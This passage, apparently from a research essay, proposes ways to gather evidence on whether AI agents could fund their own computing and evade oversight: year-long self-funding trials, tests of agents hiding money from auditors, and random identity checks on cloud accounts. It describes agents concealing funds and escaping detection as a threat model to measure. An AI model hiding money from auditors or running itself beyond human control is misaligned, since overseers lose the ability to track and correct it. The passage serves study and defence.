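Better evidence is possible, and much of it wouldn't require anyone to release a dangerous agent.

- **Profit without rescue.** An agent would have to cover its computing and everything else for a year, with no top-ups, and its operator would publish the bank statements and the model provider's bills. The operator should also announce the number of attempts in advance, since one success in 500 tries means something different from one in five. Customers should not know that they are dealing with an experiment until after they have paid, because curiosity about AI has inflated sales in several cases. They would need an easy refund.
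- **Earnings that grow with the agent's own spending.** If an agent used its profit to buy more computing and then earned more as a result, that would be the start of the loop in METR's analysis. A steady income of $140 a day would not be.
- **A test of hiding.** Researchers could ask agents to conceal a small sum from auditors who know that it exists and have the usual records to search. The share that the auditors find would replace the guesses of 20% and 90% in the calculation above. The agents would be hiding money on instruction, so the test would measure their ability and not their inclination.
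- **Random checks by cloud companies.** Firms that rent out AI chips could pick customers at random and confirm that a person or a real business is behind each account. Investigating only the suspicious ones, as firms normally do, misses any agent that looks ordinary. If 3,000 random checks found no account without a person behind it, the true share would very probably be below 0.1%.

Some results would count against the scenario. The recent progress in simulations would look much less alarming if newer models, given fair rules and enough starting money, still couldn't pay for their own computing after a year of trying. It would also count against the scenario if auditors found nearly every hidden sum, although a model released six months later might be better at evading them.
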